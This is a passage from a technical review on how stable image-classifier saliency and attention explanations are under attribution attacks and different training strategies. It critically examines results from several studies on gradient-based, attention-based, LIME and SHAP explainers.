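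In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the attack made the gradient map imitate a chosen target. Integrated gradients changed more than the two smoothed explainers. An appendix repeats the test with an attack that shifts the map's centre of mass, and integrated gradients again changed more on every measure. They conclude that models with smoothed geometry are at lower risk from attacks that transfer between explainers.

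The experiment does not test that claim because it includes no smoothed model. Every map comes from the same ordinary network, and only the explainer changes; even SmoothGrad smooths the network only to compute the explanation.

A second problem is that SmoothGrad is also more stable when attacked directly, so a small change under a reused attack does not necessarily mean that the attack transferred poorly. The reused attack needs to be compared with a direct attack on the same explainer. The paper's ImageNet results allow a rough comparison. The table shows the average share of the top 1,000 pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack.

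| Attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, against the top pixels | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Fresh, imitating a target map | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Built for the input gradient, shifting its centre of mass | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The rows are almost identical. The attack built for the gradient did as much damage to SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient as attacks aimed at them, and the average cosine distances also match closely. The targeted attacks used 1,000 images and a different objective, so small differences would not be meaningful. There is no sign that smoothing stopped the gradient attack from transferring.

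This match has two possible explanations. The explainers may share a weakness, so that a perturbation that changes the direction of the gradient also changes the direction of averages built from it. Training a network to remove that weakness should then make the maps more stable for all of them, which fits the fresh-attack results. Alternatively, the searches against integrated gradients and SmoothGrad may have been poor, finding perturbations that changed the maps little more than any others of the same size would. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, random noise alone displaced most of the top pixels. Testing random noise of the same size on the same images would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

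A proper test of their claim would compare a fresh attack on integrated gradients with a reused one, on both an ordinary network and one trained with Smooth Surface Regularization. If smoothness prevents attacks from carrying over, the reused attack should do a smaller fraction of the fresh attack's damage on the smooth network than on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues trained a smooth network for CIFAR-10 but did not reuse attacks on it.

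Reusing an attack built for one explainer makes it easier to test others that are hard to attack directly. Gradient ascent needs a differentiable explainer, and image LIME is awkward to attack this way because it uses patches and random samples. An experimenter can instead build the attack on the input gradient and run LIME on the attacked image. If the LIME map changes much more than it does between repeated runs on one image, the network is unstable for LIME as well.

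If the LIME map does not change, the result is much harder to interpret, particularly on a network trained for a stable gradient. In the earlier example, the function's kink disappears before it reaches $(1,1)$, so the gradient is constant around that point. A search that tries to change the gradient has no slope to follow and may return the input unchanged. Integrated gradients would then be unchanged too, and the reused attack would suggest perfect transfer. A new attack with random starting points would soon land across the diagonal and find the jump in integrated gradients.

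## A 2026 comparison of training strategies across eleven explainers

The experiments so far each attack only a few explainers, and none attacks Grad-CAM or attention maps on a network trained for stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues include both among the eleven explainers they attack, and they compare ordinary training with six strategies for lowering curvature. Six of the explainers are gradient-based: the input gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. The other five are built from a transformer's attention weights. The comparison uses a convolutional network and a vision transformer for each of three image datasets, Imagenette (ten classes of ImageNet), STL-10 and CIFAR-10, with 500 samples per configuration.

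The experiment shows whether a strategy that stabilizes the input gradient also stabilizes the other explainers' maps. There is no target explainer in the strict sense, because none of the strategies trains for the stability of a particular explainer.

### The strategies and the attack

| Strategy | What it does | Accuracy, ResNet-50 on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 77% |
| Softplus during training | trains the network with softplus in place of ReLU | 75% |
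| Softplus after training | swaps ReLU for softplus in the finished network | 10% |
| Gradient penalty | adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss | 84% |
| Adversarial training | trains on images perturbed to raise the loss | 78% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights | 79% |
| Large learning rate | changes the weights by larger amounts at each step | 83% |

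Transformers use GELU, another smooth activation, instead of softplus. The large learning rate for ResNet-50 is 0.5, compared with 0.005 for ordinary training. Transformers diverge if the whole network trains at a rate that large, so their final classifier uses a rate ten times lower than the rest of the network. To keep the comparison fair, training stops when the training loss reaches a fixed threshold.

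The adversarial training is extremely mild. Its perturbations have a limit of 0.0001 for the ResNet-50, hundreds of times smaller than the usual 8/255.

The attack maximises sensitivity R over perturbations of length 1, on images rescaled so that pixel values have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation before rescaling is about a quarter of the pixel range, as is typical for photographs, the perturbation has a length of about 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. The common attack of 8/255 per pixel is about fifty times larger on a 224 × 224 image. The penalty for changing the prediction has a weight of only 0.0001, so the attack can also change the class almost freely.

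With so small a penalty, R translates directly into an angle: 0.61 is about 36 degrees and 0.10 about 6.

### Why a large learning rate might help

Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend the large learning rate because it adds no computation, whereas the gradient penalty makes training about four times slower. Their Proposition 1 states that, under certain assumptions, a higher learning rate leads on average to lower input curvature. The argument links the learning rate to the weights, then the weights to the input.

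Stochastic gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient of the loss on a small batch from the weights $\theta$. Let $g_\theta$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a single training example with a squared loss and weights close to a perfect fit, each step multiplies the remaining deviation along $g_\theta$ by $1-\eta\|g_\theta\|^2$. If $\|g_\theta\|^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots by more than the last. Training can therefore settle only where $\|g_\theta\|^2\le2/\eta$.

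*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) proves the same limit for the average of $\|g_\theta\|^2$ over many examples. The proof assumes squared loss, a batch size of one and zero training error. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 400 to 4.

The step to the input relies on the first layer, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W_1$. If $u$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $W_1x$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $ux^\top$ and the gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top u$. From this, Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, obtain

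$$\|\nabla_x f\|\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|.$$

An output that responds weakly to the weights thus responds weakly to the input, unless $W_1$ is large or $x$ is small. Ma and Ying also trained a fully connected network and a VGG-11 with various settings, and found that large learning rates and small batches led to small gradients with respect to both the weights and the input.

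Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version that includes every layer:

$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big]\ \le\ \frac1c\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c\,\eta}.$$

For a single output and a squared loss, $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$ is the squared length of the input gradient and $\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)$ is the average of $\|g_\theta\|^2$. The factor $c$ is larger when the layers have small weights and carry strong signals that depend weakly on the input.

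The proposition assumes that training has nearly converged to a stable solution, that the loss has second derivatives in both weights and inputs, and that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues support the assumption about $c$ with a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The result concerns averages, so it cannot be used to rank two individual networks. It also does not extend to adaptive optimisers, which set a separate step size for each weight.

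The proof has a gap because lowering the limit does not necessarily lower the value. A network trained at 0.005 could have an average $\|g_\theta\|^2$ of 3, far below its limit of 400, while one trained at 0.5 could have an average of 3.5. The conclusion requires the value to stay close to its limit, which Mehrpanah and colleagues report as an empirical pattern.

A larger problem is that $G_x$ mostly describes the length of the gradient, while R measures its direction. The explanations in this study use the log-probability of the predicted class. With two classes, whose scores have gradients $g_1,g_2$ and Hessians $H_1,H_2$, the Hessian of the negative log-probability of the first class is

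$$p(1-p)(g_1-g_2)(g_1-g_2)^\top+(1-p)(H_2-H_1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of that class. The map itself is proportional to $g_1-g_2$. The first term, which is $G_x$, can only lengthen or shorten the map, so any change of direction comes from the second term. The proof drops the second term on the grounds that $p$ is close to 1, but both terms shrink in proportion to $1-p$. With ten classes the first term can turn the map a little, by changing the relative weights of the competing classes. The proposition is therefore a reason to expect shorter gradients at high learning rates. Joo and colleagues had already objected that lowering curvature by rescaling leaves normalised maps as unstable as before, so the case for more stable directions depends on the experiments.

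The same formula shows a weakness in the attack. On each linear piece of a ReLU network, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are zero, so the search uses only changes in the classes' weights and has no information about nearby kinks. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider the usual switch to softplus during the search unnecessary, because log-probabilities have nonzero second derivatives even in ReLU networks. These give the search a gradient to follow, but it may still miss the perturbations that change a map most.

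### Gains that spread to every gradient-based explainer

On the ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, the large learning rate made all six explainers more stable. The table gives the average R under attack.

| Strategy | Input gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
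| Softplus during training | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Softplus after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

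With the large learning rate, the attack turned gradient maps by about 6 degrees instead of 36, Grad-CAM maps by 3 instead of 13 and integrated gradients by 3 instead of 6. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, so worse classification does not explain the added stability. The perfect scores for softplus after training came from a network with chance-level accuracy.

Grad-CAM's improvement is notable because no theorem about input gradients guarantees it. In the same table, sharpness-aware minimization halved R for the input gradient but made integrated gradients less stable and did not change DeepLIFT's stability.

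Stability varies widely between images, which the averages do not show. For gradient maps under the large learning rate, R has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.24. These figures would result if 85% of the maps did not move and 15% turned by about 40 degrees. A user could still get a very unstable map from such a network.

The starting value of 0.61 is also odd. Input × gradient should move about as much as the gradient, and in the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 experiments the two scores never differ by more than 0.07, but on this network they are 0.61 and 0.12. The attack may have found a damaging perturbation for one explainer but not the other.

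Mehrpanah and colleagues' tests with random perturbations support the same conclusion. On the ordinary ResNet-50, random perturbations gave an average R of 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for input × gradient, about twice the values under the attack. The worst perturbation of a given size must give an R at least as high as the average one, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack stopped well short of the worst case. The attack took ten steps of size 0.01, and if that is the length of each step, it covered at most a tenth of the permitted distance.

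Under random perturbations, the large learning rate still lowered R from 0.23 to 0.15 for the gradient and from 0.20 to 0.11 for integrated gradients. But R rose from 0.01 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.07 to 0.11 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's large gain under attack therefore did not extend to random perturbations.

### Gains that do not spread

The large learning rate does less well on the other datasets. Each cell below lists R for ordinary training, the large learning rate and adversarial training, in that order.

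| Network and dataset | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 / 0.08 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 / 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.13 / 0.07 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL-10 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.18 / 0.14 |
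| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.05 |

On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate reduced the turn of gradient maps from 20 to 14 degrees, but increased it from 6 to 8 degrees for integrated gradients and from 3 to 7 for DeepLIFT. These increases are small in absolute terms, but each is more than six standard errors, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain them. The significance tests do not rule out differences between training runs, because they treat the 500 samples as the unit. Ivankay and colleagues found that the starting weights alone could change stability several-fold.

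Across these four networks and the ResNet-50, the large learning rate made the input gradient more stable in all five cases, Grad-CAM in four and integrated gradients in only two. One would not have predicted this order from the proofs, since integrated gradients average the gradients that became more stable. Perhaps the gradients became more stable only near the images, while the integration path runs far from them. Nobody has measured curvature along the path on these networks.

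The transformer on STL-10 had the worst result, with a negligible gain for the gradient and clear losses for the other three explainers. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, on which the transformer did not converge reliably. On Imagenette, the larger ViT-B/16 started out much more stable than the ResNet-50. Its gradient maps had an R of 0.11, and the large learning rate reduced this to 0.07.

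Adversarial training was more consistent, lowering R for the input gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on all five networks despite its tiny perturbations. Its gains were sometimes smaller, and DeepLIFT became less stable on two networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues rank the large learning rate first overall, but their ranking also counts accuracy, the computation required and the number of settings to tune. Adversarial training has the better record in this comparison for someone who doesn't know which explainer a user will choose.

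*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* offers a partial check, using stronger adversarial training and two explainers, the gradient and integrated gradients, on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. Under Gaussian noise, maps from the adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure than maps from ordinary networks. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. This measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for the gradient and from 4.25 to 4.48 for integrated gradients. A robust network's outputs change less, which can raise the ratio even if the map has also become steadier. Results for both explainers changed in the same direction in every case.

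On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty failed on the ResNet-18 even for the input gradient, whose length it penalises. R rose from 0.35 to 0.57 (20 to 33 degrees). It also rose from 0.27 to 0.55 for Grad-CAM, from 0.16 to 0.43 for guided backpropagation and from 0.11 to 0.13 for integrated gradients. On Imagenette, the same penalty at the same strength had reduced R for all four methods. The penalty may have raised R on CIFAR-10 because it shortens gradients, which makes their direction easier to change.

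### How much the correlation between explainers shows

Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the stability of different explainers is highly correlated on Imagenette. Their averages for ordinary training and the six strategies allow a rough check on both datasets. For the ResNet-50 on Imagenette, the input gradient's R has a correlation of 0.93 with Grad-CAM's R and 0.62 with that of integrated gradients. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.84.

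Integrated gradients follow the input gradient fairly closely on CIFAR-10, even though the large learning rate moved them in opposite directions there. Most of the correlation comes from the two extremes, softplus after training (0.02 for both the gradient and integrated gradients) and the gradient penalty (0.57 for the gradient and 0.13 for integrated gradients). Ordinary training and the large learning rate lie in between, where small departures from the trend are enough to reverse the order.

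Given a strong correlation, stable gradient maps are a reasonable sign that other gradient-based maps are stable too, at least when the differences are large. For a moderate gain, such as the fall from 0.35 to 0.24, they are not a substitute for testing the explainer that people will use with an attack.

### Attention maps under softmax

The five attention-based explainers start from the same weights. They are last-layer attention, attention rollout, the mean of the attention over all layers, attention flow, and gradient-weighted attention. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities and computes how much can flow from each image patch to the output, while gradient-weighted attention combines attention with its gradients. Attention maps moved less under the original attack, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a stronger one, with fifty steps of size 0.05. The scores are therefore not comparable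 with those of the gradient-based explainers.

The table shows R before and after the switch to a large learning rate, for softmax attention and for the unnormalised attention that Mehrpanah and colleagues propose to replace it.

| Attention and dataset | Last layer | Mean over layers | Rollout | Flow | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Imagenette | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
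| Softmax, STL-10 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| Softmax, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.85 |
| Unnormalised, Imagenette | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 1.01 |
| Unnormalised, STL-10 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 1.22 |
| Unnormalised, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 1.14 → 1.22 |

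On Imagenette with softmax, the large learning rate increased the turn of rollout maps from 7 to 20 degrees, although it made gradient maps more stable. The gradient penalty had a similar effect, raising R for rollout to 0.30. Adversarial training lowered R slightly, to 0.10, and the remaining strategies made almost no difference. Only two of the six strategies made rollout maps less stable, and they were also the two that most improved accuracy.

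Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the pattern by entropy, proposing that a lower attainable entropy permits larger changes in attention. The mean entropies on Imagenette partly fit this explanation. Mean entropy is 5.26 after ordinary training, against a maximum of 5.27 given in the paper. The gradient penalty lowers it to 5.02 and the large learning rate to 5.03. But although these two networks have almost the same entropy, R for last-layer attention is 0.23 on one and 0.14 on the other, and 0.14 is also the value after ordinary training.

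Entropy cannot explain the gain from adversarial training either. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization both give a mean entropy of 5.27, but sharpness-aware minimization left rollout unchanged at 0.12. The ordinary network's entropy was already so close to the maximum that it could barely increase.

An entropy that high also means the ordinary network's maps are nearly blank. A shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to attention shares that typically differ from their average by about 14%, which puts a map roughly 8 degrees from a uniform one. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explainers on convolutional networks and transformers, describes the same combination on ViT-B/16, where attention rollout is very stable but its maps are almost flat and do not locate anything. The large learning rate produced more concentrated maps, which have more content to lose under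 attack. Part of the apparent loss of stability therefore comes from comparing these maps with nearly blank ones.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile with the entropy account. The ordinary transformer's mean entropy is 4.15883 out of a possible 4.15888, yet the attack turned its last-layer attention by 54 degrees. Two maps with that entropy would normally differ by only about a degree, so the attacked maps were probably much less uniform than the clean ones. The proposition concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, whereas the tables give the average over samples, which is evidently a poor predictor of what an attack can do.

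The bound behind the proposition comes from *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023), which shows that some inputs and weights reach the lowest entropy the bound allows. The paper does not show that an attack on a trained network would reach that minimum, so it does not close this gap.

The large learning rate also reduced the instability of last-layer attention on CIFAR-10 from 0.91 to 0.00, with softmax still in place. Mean attention and gradient-weighted attention also became more stable. Softmax therefore does not always prevent attention from becoming more stable. But a score of zero may mean that the last layer produces nearly the same map for every image.

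### Attention without normalisation

Unnormalised attention applies an activation function to the vectors that softmax attention compares, then uses their products directly as attention weights, so a position's weights need not sum to 1. With GELU as the activation, the large learning rate improved three of the five explainers on Imagenette and four on CIFAR-10. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that removing the normalisation restores the gains.

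On Imagenette, though, the improvement starts from a much less stable network. With unnormalised attention and a large learning rate, R is 0.33 for last-layer attention and 0.17 for rollout, compared with 0.14 and 0.12 for the ordinary softmax network without any special training. Only attention flow is more stable than on the softmax network, with an R of 0.15 against 0.19. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unnormalised maps because they are less blank, but switching from softmax to unnormalised attention does not make rollout maps more stable.

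Gradient-weighted attention became less stable on all three datasets. On STL-10 it rose from 40 to 75 degrees, and rollout rose from 7 to 36. Mehrpanah and colleagues again point to the shortage of training data, and they found that the unnormalised network generalised worse on STL-10.

The choice of activation matters just as much. On Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that maps further from uniform were more sensitive with ReLU, softplus, ELU+1 (a smooth function that stays positive) and cosine similarity, as they were with softmax. Only GELU reversed the relationship. Softplus and GELU are similar functions, and the paper gives no tested explanation for the difference.

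Attention that used these activations but kept the normalisation behaved much like softmax, which supports the claim that normalisation has an effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues call removing normalisation necessary but not sufficient. The results for the other four activations show that removing it is not sufficient, but the softmax results on CIFAR-10 suggest that removing it is not always necessary.

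## LIME and SHAP on networks trained for robust predictions

No published study seems to have trained a network for stable gradients or integrated gradients and then measured whether its LIME or KernelSHAP explanations are stable. The available evidence comes from networks trained for something else, such as robust predictions, low curvature or a small Lipschitz constant. Some of these experiments change the input, as an attribution attack does, but many test a different kind of stability by keeping the input fixed and changing the explainer's settings or retraining the network.

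### Smoother networks and nearby inputs

Khan and colleagues proved a theorem about the link between SHAP and the Lipschitz constant, and also tested the link by comparing the explanations of nearby points from the same dataset. When they trained networks with a limit on the Lipschitz constant, a larger share of nearby pairs received similar SHAP explanations. The same was true of two other explainers that work by removing features: RISE, which averages the network's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input that keep a given feature, and CXPlain, which measures the effect of removing one feature alone.

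The limit, which comes from Gouk and colleagues, caps how far each layer can stretch a vector. It therefore also holds for inputs with half their features missing. SHAP uses such inputs, and training on small perturbations gives no guarantee for them. Khan and colleagues also cite Fel and colleagues, who found that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does, are easier to explain.

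Comparing pairs of data points is a less demanding test than an attack, which searches for the worst neighbour. The measure also uses absolute distances, so shrinking every score improves it. But in a plot of simulated data, the SHAP explanations of neighbouring points became more alike in direction as well as length, which suggests a real gain.

For LIME, the nearest equivalent is *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019). Its main method rewards a network for being close to linear around each training point. LIME needs almost the same property, because its sampling noise is proportional to the error of its linear fit. On SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, the training significantly improved every measure of LIME's quality, including its stability. However, LIME is hardly a held-out explainer here, because the training objective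 also fits local linear models.

A second version of the method rewards stable explanations directly. On handwritten digits, it cut the average distance between an image's explanation and that of a random neighbour from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. This more than 8,000-fold drop is hard to interpret without knowing the magnitude of the explanations.

### Changing the explainer's settings

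Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. For each image and network, their main experiments changed only the explainer's settings. They used 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate overall, at 50.9% for GoogLeNet and 56.3% for ResNet-50, compared with 68.9% and 75.6% for the ordinary versions.

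The table shows the average similarity, measured by SSIM, between maps made with different settings. SSIM compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Arrows point from the ordinary network's value to the adversarially trained network's. Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image and records how much the output changes. Its two rows use different sets of patch sizes. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area to blur that lowers the class score as much as possible.

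| Explainer | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.74 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.95 |
| LIME | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| Occlusion, first set | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Occlusion, second set | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.69 |

SmoothGrad gained the most on GoogLeNet. Its maps from an adversarially trained network were nearly the same with 50 noisy copies of the image as with 800, which means that the gradients at those copies differed little from their average. With noise of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a copy of a 224 × 224 colour image is typically at a distance of about 58 from the original, while the training perturbations for GoogLeNet had a maximum length of 3. If both figures use the same scale, adversarial training steadied the gradient at about 20 times the distance of the largest training perturbation. It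 may also help on the partly blanked images that LIME uses, although blanking patches is very different from adding noise.

The LIME results support this only weakly. SSIM rose by about 0.12 on both networks, but Bansal and colleagues saw no significant difference overall when they changed LIME's random seed or doubled its copies from 500 to 1,000. Using 150 patches instead of 50 did not help either. They suggest that training against changes to individual pixels does little for an explainer that removes whole patches. Another of their similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps, was high for every network, but it is a poor test of LIME because two runs on the same image use the same patches and so share many edges.

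Greater consistency did not make LIME more accurate. When Bansal and colleagues used LIME's maps to locate the main object, the average error rose slightly, from 0.326 to 0.333 on GoogLeNet and from 0.295 to 0.330 on ResNet-50.

Like LIME, Meaningful Perturbation evaluates the network on altered images, but it gained far more from robust training. The supplement to *SAM* offers a likely reason. Meaningful Perturbation finds the area it blurs by gradient descent, and this search settled after about 10 steps on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 but kept fluctuating on the ordinary one. The gain may therefore come from smoother gradients during the search, a step LIME doesn't have.

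Changing the seed also shows how much of LIME's apparent instability in a test with perturbed inputs could come from sampling noise. This noise may have distorted earlier results on text. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that an earlier experiment may have underestimated LIME's stability, and cites later work by Burger and colleagues that measured the instability of the sampling itself. Tabular data have a similar problem. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left LIME and SHAP out of its main analysis because their average robustness scores on an ordinary neural network were below 0.5, much lower than DeepLIFT's.

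### Changing the input

Bansal and colleagues ran one test with perturbed inputs, but only for the plain gradient. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image. The rank correlation between the maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times higher on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. The ratio is this large only because the correlation on the ordinary networks was close to zero.

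Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, tested more explainers and came to the less favourable conclusion that adversarial training makes attributions more robust on small datasets but not on larger ones. Their evidence for small datasets is strongest for integrated gradients, which they tested with both an attribution attack and random noise of the same maximum size per pixel. The table gives the top-$k$ intersection, with $k=1000$ for Flower and 100 for the other two.

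| Dataset and perturbation | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random noise | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Flower, attack | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Flower, random noise | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable under the attack on all three datasets, but slightly less stable under random noise on MNIST. This complicates the comparison with ImageNet, where Kamath and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network only with random noise. The next table shows a separate set of noise tests of six explainers. Arrows again point from ordinary to adversarial training.

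| Explainer, random noise | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.26 → 0.19 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.10 → 0.24 |

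Dataset size does not explain this pattern well. MNIST is the simplest of the three datasets, and most explainers became less stable on it too. On ImageNet there was no general loss of stability, since adversarial training more than halved the input gradient's score and almost doubled DeepLIFT's.

The ImageNet figures for the gradient also conflict with other work. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 74% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after an attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Random noise should do less damage than an attack of the same size, yet only 17% stayed in Kamath and colleagues' test. The two groups may have used different versions of the network, scaled the noise differently or combined the colour channels differently. Part of the loss also comes from small shifts in position, since the gap between the two networks shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06 on a measure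 that accepts a top pixel within three pixels of its old position. The scores for GradSHAP and input × gradient also look odd, because they agree to four decimal places on the adversarially trained ImageNet network even though GradSHAP draws random reference inputs.

The SHAP method in these experiments is GradSHAP, so none of them tests KernelSHAP. Kamath and colleagues also describe earlier work by Chalasani and colleagues (2020), who proved that adversarial training leads to stable integrated gradients. Chalasani and colleagues also tested DeepSHAP, which passes contributions back through the layers much as DeepLIFT does, and showed that its maps become sparser, with the scores concentrated on fewer pixels. This is not evidence of stability, because a sparse map can still change when the input changes slightly.

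### Changing the training data or the random seed

When a company updates its model, a person may receive a new explanation even though nothing about them has changed. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, using tabular data on life expectancy, loan applications and income. They trained a small network, changed the training data slightly, trained again and compared the two networks' explanations of the same inputs. Theirs is the only study here that combines low-curvature training with both LIME and KernelSHAP.

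Meyer and colleagues reduced curvature by replacing ReLU with softplus, and varied the weight decay. On the life expectancy data, they trained first on the years before 2012 and then on all years. Without weight decay, the average gradient changed by 0.295. A decay of 0.001 reduced this to 0.150, and a decay of 0.01 reduced it to 0.003. With the decay at 0.001, switching from ReLU to softplus with $\beta=5$ reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.076. These are absolute distances, and weight decay shrinks the gradients themselves, so the hundredfold improvement surely overstates the gain. But they found the same trends in measures that depend only on which features rank highest and on their signs. They report that lower curvature and stronger weight decay also made LIME and KernelSHAP more stable.

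Their theory covers only gradients. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights before and after the update, $d(D_1,D_2)$ the distance between the datasets and $\gamma$ the weight decay, they derive

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the input and $C$ is usually small. A second bound turns a small change in the weights into a small change in the gradient, with a factor that grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function. The first proof needs the loss without weight decay to be convex around the new solution, which minimising the combined loss does not ensure.

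A similar argument works for SHAP. Shapley values are weighted sums of outputs, so if the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\Delta$ on every partial input, each Shapley value changes by at most $2\Delta$. A small change in the weights keeps $\Delta$ small at any given input, whether or not the input resembles the data. LIME and SHAP can therefore be stable under retraining for the same reason as the gradient. The argument does not apply when the network is fixed and the input changes.

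The same training settings can improve one kind of stability and worsen the other. Meyer and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches made gradients change more after retraining. But Ma and Ying obtained smaller input gradients with these settings, and Mehrpanah and colleagues used a large learning rate to make gradient maps more stable under attack.

Meyer and colleagues give detailed scores for LIME and KernelSHAP for one ordinary setting, ReLU with a weight decay of 0.001. On the loan data, an average of 51% of the top three features stayed in the top three with the same sign for the gradient, compared with 63% for LIME, 64% for KernelSHAP and 94% for SmoothGrad. Another measure is the share of applicants for whom every top feature kept its sign, even if it dropped out of the top three. This share was 91% for KernelSHAP but only 45% for LIME, so the two methods can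 differ in stability on the same networks.

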